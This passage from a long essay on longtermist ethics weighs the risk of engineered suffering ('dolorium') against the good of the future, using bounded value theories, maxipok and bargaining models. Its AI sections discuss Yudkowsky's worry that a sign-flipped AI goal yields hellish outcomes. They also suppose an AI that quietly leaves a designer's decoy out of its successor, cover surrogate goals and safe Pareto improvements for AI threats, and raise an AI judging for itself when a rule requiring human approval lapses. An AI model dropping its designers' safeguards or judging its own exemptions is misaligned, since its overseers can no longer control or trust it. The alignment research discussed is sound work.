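Suppose we change only Flourishing in the badly run world, to −3 percent. The average across the two worlds is still +8 percent, but the future that somebody saves is now worth −1.9 percent. So someone could correctly believe that the future is good on average and still do harm by preventing a catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell mention this possibility in a footnote and suggest that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also be more prone to threats and other causes of astronomical suffering. Whether this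 happens in practice depends on how closely the risk of extinction is correlated with the risk of terrible futures, which nobody has measured.

### A product that can't be negative

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a different model from S × F to show how one flaw can ruin a future. It multiplies factors such as happiness and autonomy and can't score any future below zero. It therefore leaves out the worst case, and its average of about 0.03 for five factors looks disappointing but safe.

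Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't fix this. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a future that was both miserable and enslaved could score as a good one. It makes more sense to calculate the good with the product and then subtract the bad:

value = (product of the factors) − *k* × (share of resources spent on bads)

Here a "bad" is something like dolorium that does as much harm per unit of resources as the best use does good. At an exchange rate of 10, the average of 0.03 falls to zero if 0.3 percent of resources go to bads. Multiplication makes good futures rare, which keeps the average low enough for very little suffering to cancel it out. Dolorium therefore matters more if people could easily miss the best future, as they could in the model.

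In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agrees that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He says he and MacAskill left them out to make a more focused argument about improving good futures, not because they think negative ones are very unlikely or safe to ignore. He also warns that a future scoring near zero need not be barren. A world with everything good about ours and none of the pain might score only 0.00001, because the best possible future would be so much larger and better.

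### If value has a limit

In the calculations so far, twice as much hedonium is twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. MacAskill compares a guarantee of this with a gamble that has a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect future and otherwise ends in extinction. Humanity could eventually affect about 10²² stars, so anyone who adds up value this way, without limit, has to say that the gamble is vastly better, a conclusion that many people dislike.

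One way to avoid this is to suppose that goodness approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling applied to the whole universe, it would make little practical difference. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humans could move its total value only a tiny distance along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost straight. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference that humanity makes.

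Here is a simple function with a ceiling of 1. If *x* is the number of star systems devoted to good things, their value is

*g*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*)

One star system is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75 and ten are worth 0.999. Common-sense utopia then has half the maximum possible value, so nobody needs to risk it for a chance at more galaxies.

The next step is to decide how bads enter the calculation. A theory can cap goods and bads separately and then subtract:

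value = *g*(goods) − *g*(bads)

Or it can subtract first and then cap the result, which *Better Futures* calls joint aggregation:

value = *g*(goods − bads)

(If bads exceed goods, the second formula gives the same figure as it would for an equal surplus of goods, with a minus sign.)

Suppose humanity fills one of the 10²² star systems with bads and all the others with goods. With separate caps, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.5. The total falls just short of 0.5, the level at which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great". So filling one part in 10²² with bads is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The same share of the world's wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

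The next table also includes a version with separate caps in which the value of goods is limited but the harm from bads is not. In that version, each star system of bads subtracts about 0.69, the same rate at which the first goods add value.

| Star systems of bads, out of 10²² | Separate caps | Separate, with no floor | Joint cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.39 | 1 |
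| 10 | 0.001 | −5.9 | 1 |
| A quarter of them | 0 | about −1.7 × 10²¹ | 1 |

A ceiling on the value of goods was meant to stop people from gambling everything on a vast future. If goods and bads are capped separately, the ceiling also makes people extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering, because good things in the rest of the universe can no longer add enough value to make up for it. If bads have no floor, two bad star systems are enough to make the future worse than extinction.

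Joint aggregation avoids this but has its own strange result. A future with a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of bads that exactly balance them is as good as extinction. Adding one solar system of common-sense utopia makes it mostly great, although it still contains a million galaxies of bads. The same thing happens in the worked example if 1 percent of resources actually go to hedonium and 0.01 percent to dolorium. Raising the exchange rate from 99 to 101 then moves the future's score from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1.

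A floor under bads doesn't seem plausible either. If a universe were already so bad that it had nearly reached the floor, more torture would barely lower its value. With separate caps on goods and bads, adding any amount of torture would then be an improvement as long as it came with a little happiness. MacAskill thinks this is totally wrong, and it's hard to disagree. The least implausible theory with a ceiling may therefore be the one that caps goods separately and puts no floor under bads. That theory also gives dolorium the most weight.

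### Averaging over moral theories

People who aren't sure which of these theories is right might try to take an average. MacAskill gives example scores for three versions of utilitarianism:

| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the three are equally likely to be right, the worst future has an average score of −3,334. The best future would have to be more than 3,334 times as likely as the worst for a gamble between them to be better than extinction.

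But this assumes that the best future is equally good on all three theories, which MacAskill calls an arbitrary choice. We could instead assume that the worst future is equally bad on all three and score it −1. The best future would then score only 0.0001 on the last theory and average about 0.67 across the three, so it would need to be only 1.5 times as likely as the worst future to offset it.

MacAskill finds both methods implausible because the weight they give to each theory depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. It would be absurd if this discovery had made the theory without limits almost irrelevant.

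He suggests comparing the theories in pairs. The two without a floor seem to agree about how bad a given amount of suffering is, and the two with a ceiling seem to agree about how good a given amount of happiness is. If we rescale the table to fit both judgments, the best future gets an average of about 0.33 and the worst about −0.67, so the best would need to be twice as likely as the worst to balance it. This looks more reasonable than a ratio in the thousands, though it relies on intuitions about when two theories agree. In all three calculations, the worst future gets more weight than the best, even though each theory is assumed to be equally likely to be right.

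### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

If value has no limit, even a tiny chance of dolorium could affect what people should do. A one in ten billion chance of turning 10²² star systems into dolorium amounts to a trillion star systems of dolorium in expectation. The same problem arises with more familiar kinds of suffering. If there is a one in a million chance that humans will spread wild animals to a million planets like Earth, that adds, in expectation, as many suffering animals as Earth has now. This could cancel out everything humans might do for the animals here, but nobody can check whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

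The doubt applies equally to hedonium. A one in ten billion chance of filling the universe with bliss is also worth a trillion star systems in expectation, so someone who dismisses the chance of agony should dismiss the chance of bliss too. Limiting how much good outcomes can count, but not how much bad ones can, stops tiny chances of bliss from dominating a decision but lets tiny chances of agony do so. This may be acceptable to someone who already thinks suffering has priority, but otherwise it is an odd result of trying to avoid extreme gambles.

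Ignoring any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million, is unreliable because a probability depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. If the chance of dolorium is one in 100,000, it is above the cutoff. But if we split this chance equally among a thousand people who might build it, each has a one in 100 million chance, and ignoring each of them means ignoring the whole risk. A cutoff also has to apply to the probability of the outcome, not to one person's influence over it. Otherwise nobody whose work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion would have a reason to do it, even if a hundred million such people could together lower it by 10 percentage points.

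People could also value outcomes without limit but refuse to act on extreme gambles. MacAskill points out that a theory about which outcomes are better doesn't by itself require people to take every gamble with a higher expected value. They would still need a rule for which gambles are too extreme, and that rule might have the same problem as the cutoff.

Anthis more modestly proposes that people should sometimes treat an expected value close to zero as zero, because the evidence about the far future is weak and speculative. In the worked example, someone with an exchange rate between 90 and 110 would then stop asking whether survival is slightly good or slightly bad. They could still try to change what the future contains if humanity survives, since at that exchange rate halving the dolorium would do about as much good as increasing the hedonium by half.

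These doubts are strongest when the probability is tiny and only a guess. They are much weaker for a chance of one in 10,000, since most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing. Both of Dickens's estimates for dolorium are higher than that, so someone who believes either one can't dismiss dolorium as too improbable. They can question the estimate, but then they should question his estimate for hedonium too.

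## Plans that put avoiding the worst outcome first

Someone who thinks the worst future deserves extra weight still needs a rule for choosing between plans. Here are three:

- Expected value: choose the plan whose outcomes are best on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability.
- Maxipok: choose the plan with the best chance of an "OK outcome", which Bostrom defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers this as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern.
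- Worst-first: choose the plan with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, and consider anything else only to break a tie.

Suppose there are two plans, with these invented probabilities:

| | Eutopia | Extinction | Anti-eutopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Cautious plan | 50% | 49% | 1% |

Maxipok favours the bold plan, which has the better chance of eutopia. Worst-first favours the cautious plan, which has half the chance of anti-eutopia. Which plan has the higher expected value depends on how bad anti-eutopia is. If eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and anti-eutopia −*w*, the bold plan is worth 0.60 − 0.02*w* and the cautious plan is worth 0.50 − 0.01*w*. The bold plan is better if *w* is below 10, and the cautious plan is better if *w* is above 10. If *w* is 100, the bold plan is worth −1.4 and the cautious plan −0.5, so both are worse than extinction.

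Maxipok treats extinction and anti-eutopia as equally bad, so it would still favour the bold plan if the 38 percent chance of extinction became a 38 percent chance of anti-eutopia. Worst-first puts too much weight on avoiding anti-eutopia. It would favour certain extinction over both plans, and it would sacrifice any chance of eutopia to lower the risk of anti-eutopia from 1 percent to 0.999999 percent. It also ignores hells that are less bad than the worst one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats it as fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If so, a 10 percent chance of the smaller hell is as bad as a 1 percent chance of the larger one.

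The same essay gives an example in which maxipok does harm even without an anti-eutopia. Terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and the chance that they will do so this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove this risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5 percent less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. The change in expected value is then

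(change in *P*) × (old *K*) + (new *P*) × (change in *K*) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

Under maxipok, only the first term counts, so the government is the better choice. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Forethought doubts that likely futures are so polarized, because different groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently.

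A commenter on the companion post *Against Maxipok* replied that most changes with predictable effects on the far future would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Such changes would themselves count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to avoid them. This reply makes the 5 percent example look unusual, but it doesn't solve the problem of anti-eutopia, because the rule still doesn't distinguish a disappointing future from a hellish one.

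A more reasonable kind of caution gives the worst outcome a finite weight. If *w* is 50, shifting one percentage point of probability from anti-eutopia to extinction is worth giving up as much as 50 points of eutopia. But this is an expected-value calculation again, and people's estimates of *w* differ enormously. People who disagree about *w* can agree more easily on plans that make the worst future less likely and hardly affect the best one. Several people have tried to find such plans.

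### Keeping the design away from the worst

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a plan like this for AI design. He would keep an advanced AI's design far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than the AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He calls the risk of such an outcome a hyperexistential risk.

If engineers build an AI to maximise V, a complete description of what humans value, changing one sign would make it maximise −V instead. Anyone who wants to extort the AI could also use V to find the most effective threat, because a complete description of what is good also identifies the worst possible outcome.

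One could reply that many useful machines are close to broken ones. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and people just try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks trying to prevent errors may be the best anyone can do about extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it. But he argues that most simple goals would kill us and far fewer would lead to fates worse than death, so designers can stay a long way from those few.

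Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goal. The AI would regard a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst possible thing, so if its goal were reversed, it would fill the universe with those pieces of paper. He thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would make the paper unless the AI minded it, and would therefore leave the decoy out when designing its successor.

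He prefers not to give early systems a full description of human values. These systems would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effects that their operators hadn't approved. Reversing such a system's goal wouldn't lead it to dolorium, because nothing in the system would identify dolorium as especially bad. People training it with labelled examples would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". In the 2019 accident with the reversed reward, a single label for everything unacceptable would probably have given the model a vaguer target.

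The main drawback of building an AI that doesn't know what humans value is that it can't aim for eutopia. Yudkowsky accepts this for early systems and says they shouldn't try to learn human values in general. Leaving only pain out of an AI's goal has a drawback too, since the AI would have no reason to avoid causing pain while pursuing that goal.

It would also be hard to check whether an AI's design is far enough from one that would pursue the worst outcome. An AI trained on a large share of human writing will have read descriptions of hell, whatever labels people use. The danger is that errors could turn that knowledge into a goal, and nobody can reliably measure how many errors that would take.

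### Giving threats a harmless target

A reversed sign is an accident, but someone can also threaten to make dolorium on purpose. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a defence in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The defence uses the same kind of decoy as Yudkowsky's piece of paper.

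In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a useless ball of metal and she stays alive. A civilisation that fears dolorium could build AIs with a similar goal, so that if a negotiation fails and a threat is carried out, the result is platinum spheres rather than dolorium.

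This can benefit Bob too, so he has a reason to go along with it. Suppose he demands 10 units of wealth and Alice pays 80 percent of the time, whichever threat he uses. Carrying out the original threat costs him 3 units and does 1,000 units of harm to what Alice originally cared about. Making the sphere costs him 2 units and does no harm by her original standards.

| Bob's threat | Alice's expected loss, by her original goals | Bob's expected gain |
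|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 |
| The sphere | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 |

Alice still expects to lose 8 units, so the sphere doesn't stop Bob from extorting money or using it to become more powerful. Baumann says that other measures would have to deal with that. He also lists conditions that the new goal has to meet:

- It must not get in the way of ordinary life, so it should concern something very rare, or matter to Alice only when somebody is threatening her.
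- It must be unrelated to what she already cares about. If her new goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals at once.
- It should let Bob raise the stakes, e.g. by making a bigger sphere. Otherwise he might add a death threat to make her give in.
- Bob must believe that she has really changed.

The new goal should also leave threats about as profitable as before. If they become more profitable, Bob will make more of them. If they become less profitable, he might attack what Alice originally cared about to punish her for changing her goals. This balance is hard to get right because advances in mining could make platinum spheres much cheaper. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

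Yudkowsky's objection to his own decoy applies here too, since Alice may want to drop the sphere from her goals as soon as people start threatening to make it. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new goals, or be an agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance and sticks to it. Such an agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would treat threats about spheres as serious. These replies weaken the objection, but someone would still have to build an AI that reliably behaves this way.

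Surrogate goals are now part of a larger research programme. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni looks for changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. He gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands add up to 120 percent, so they can't both be met, and neither successor can back down. Instead of fighting, the AIs could agree in advance to simulate the war and honour the result. They would make the same demands as before, so neither would give up any bargaining power. But a simulation detailed enough to include suffering soldiers could defeat the purpose, so it would have to predict the outcome without creating minds that suffer.

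Making conflict less harmful might also encourage people to demand more, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. One condition DiGiovanni considers is that each side makes the same demands whether or not the other joins the arrangement. That requires each side to check what the other *would* have demanded, which may be difficult even for AIs that can inspect each other's code.

DiGiovanni also worries that other safety measures could rule out surrogate goals by accident. A company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. But people would have to trust the AI to judge honestly whether the exception applied, and the original rule was meant to avoid relying on that trust.

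This work is at an early stage. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports first tests of whether AI models will make commitments that rule out such arrangements, and says a staff shortage is holding up progress. DiGiovanni says it's unclear how well results from current models will apply to future ones. Nobody can test the idea on the case that matters most, in which a very powerful AI is deciding whether to carry out an astronomical threat.

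### Why a ban on dolorium looks cheap

People with very different values can often do better by making a deal. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better as a result, although neither has changed the other's mind.

A ban on dolorium could work in much the same way. Take the invented forecast from the discussion of human survival, in which 1 percent of all resources go to hedonium and 0.01 percent go to dolorium. Suppose a ban would prevent all of the dolorium, and enforcing it would use up one hundredth of what would have gone to hedonium. If a universe of hedonium is worth 1, the future is worth:

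| | Exchange rate of 1 | Exchange rate of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a ban | +0.0099 | −0.09 |
| With a ban | +0.0099 | +0.0099 |

The hedonist neither gains nor loses from the ban, because a hedonist also thinks dolorium is bad. The person who gives suffering a thousand times as much weight gains about 0.1, ten times the value of all the hedonium. Without the ban, that person would prefer an empty universe to a settled one, but with it they mildly prefer a settled one. The two sides can therefore make a deal in which the hedonist supports the ban and the other person stops opposing the settlement of space.

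They can make this deal because they care about different things. Forethought points out that people with similar values may have less to offer each other. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, they may gain less from trading with each other than from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. The same could be true of two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best.

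The bargain is less attractive to someone with a lexical view. A ban that prevented 99 percent of the dolorium would still allow some, and on that view no amount of hedonium could make up for it. This person should still support the ban but might keep opposing settlement, and then the hedonist would get much less in return.

Both sides also have to trust each other for a very long time. Settlers could abandon the agreement once they reached a distant galaxy, and because the universe is expanding, others might never be able to catch up with them. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would prevent this.

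### Norms against threats

How little people have to give up for the ban depends on what would happen without an agreement. In the table, the person with an exchange rate of 1,000 would give up nearly all the hedonium in the universe to get rid of the dolorium. Anyone who noticed this could announce plans to build dolorium and ask for something in return for stopping. Even people who didn't want dolorium would have a reason to pretend they did.

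Forethought distinguishes threats from ordinary trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. After a fair trade, each side is glad that the other exists. This suggests that people bargaining about the future should compare every offer with a world in which nobody makes dolorium, and should never reward anyone for not making it.

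Preventing threats would help people with many different moral views. If nobody carries out threats, Forethought expects trade to lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view it considers, except those on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources. It therefore recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some downsides. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

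A norm against carrying out threats would also discourage people from making them, since nobody gives in to a threat they don't expect anyone to carry out. But the people who would most like to make threats have the most reason to break the norm, so somebody would have to enforce it.

Punishing someone for making a threat requires threatening to punish them, though the punishment could be to take away resources without making anyone suffer. It can also be hard to tell a threat from a trade. If a group says it will stop selling energy to its neighbours unless they treat their digital workers better, it might be blackmailing them or just choosing its customers. Baumann thinks this distinction would be difficult for computers too. He suggests adopting surrogate goals before trying tougher measures, so that any retaliation hits the harmless surrogate.

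The greatest danger may come from whoever has enough power to enforce the norm everywhere. Suppose an enforcer removes a one-in-1,000 chance of anti-eutopia but makes the future 5 percent less valuable, like the world government in Forethought's example. Creating the enforcer is worthwhile only if *w* is more than about 50. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a sadist takes control of the enforcer and creates an anti-eutopia, creating it isn't worthwhile at any value of *w*.

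To make such mistakes easier to correct, Forethought suggests sharing power among several countries and companies, and requiring major laws about space and digital minds to expire unless people renew them. Sharing power seems useful, but an expiry date is risky for a ban on dolorium, because the ban is needed for as long as anyone might be tempted to make it. A permanent ban on something that almost every moral view condemns is also less likely to lock in a mistake than a permanent law about what people should build.

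### Waiting before settling space

Another proposal is to wait before spreading through the universe. Waiting could prevent people from sending out self-copying probes with badly chosen goals, or founding colonies that nobody could later stop from mistreating the minds they create. It wouldn't do much about threats, or about sadists who are willing to wait.

*The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that whoever reaches space first will probably make very serious moral mistakes, as people always have, so humanity should spend a long time thinking about ethics before anyone takes over the stars. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that if several groups rush to settle space with little governance, any later agreement, including one to pause for reflection, could become far harder to reach.

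By Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, waiting loses very little value. If a civilisation could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years would lose about a millionth of the value. At a *w* of 10, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of anti-eutopia by more than one in ten million. The larger losses would probably come from risks during the delay. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance that humanity dies out in that time, when settlements would have saved it, would reduce expected value by about a thousand times as much as the lost time.

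Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, gives a reason to think that delaying space settlement adds little extinction risk for now. He believes humanity should eventually settle space to survive, but argues that settlements won't be an effective way to ensure survival for the foreseeable future. The delay could also be much shorter than 1,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that people can't freeze progress for a millennium to think. It argues that something close to Ord's "Long Reflection" would still be possible, because AI could soon do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. But more thinking wouldn't guarantee agreement, and people who didn't care about ethics could ignore the results.

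A ban would also have to stop the least cautious people from going first. If everyone except one reckless group waited, that group could claim the galaxies, and the delay would have made the future worse. A worldwide ban therefore needs strong enforcement, which brings back the problem of a permanent enforcer. Forethought mentions a milder option, an explicit but temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. This would be easier to undo, but people might be no wiser when it expired.

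In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a philosopher who posts on the EA Forum as Caleb argues that humanity should not begin any effectively irreversible colonisation until somebody has demonstrated robust constraints that would limit suffering. This would rule out sending microbes to other star systems, founding colonies that can expand by themselves and launching self-copying probes, but it would allow exploration that people could still call off.

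The constraints would be hard to demonstrate. Engineers could test whether a probe obeys an order to shut down, but nobody can run a billion-year trial across several galaxies, so requiring certainty would turn the delay into a permanent ban. Matti Häyry argued that aiming to settle space is irrational and morally impermissible because it exposes future people to serious risks they didn't choose. In a related criticism, Steven Firth replies that this kind of precaution treats staying at home as morally neutral. Staying at home also has consequences, such as leaving the universe to another civilisation that might treat its minds worse. A workable condition would therefore need a limit on acceptable remaining risk and a standard of evidence, and people with different values of *w* would probably set these very differently.
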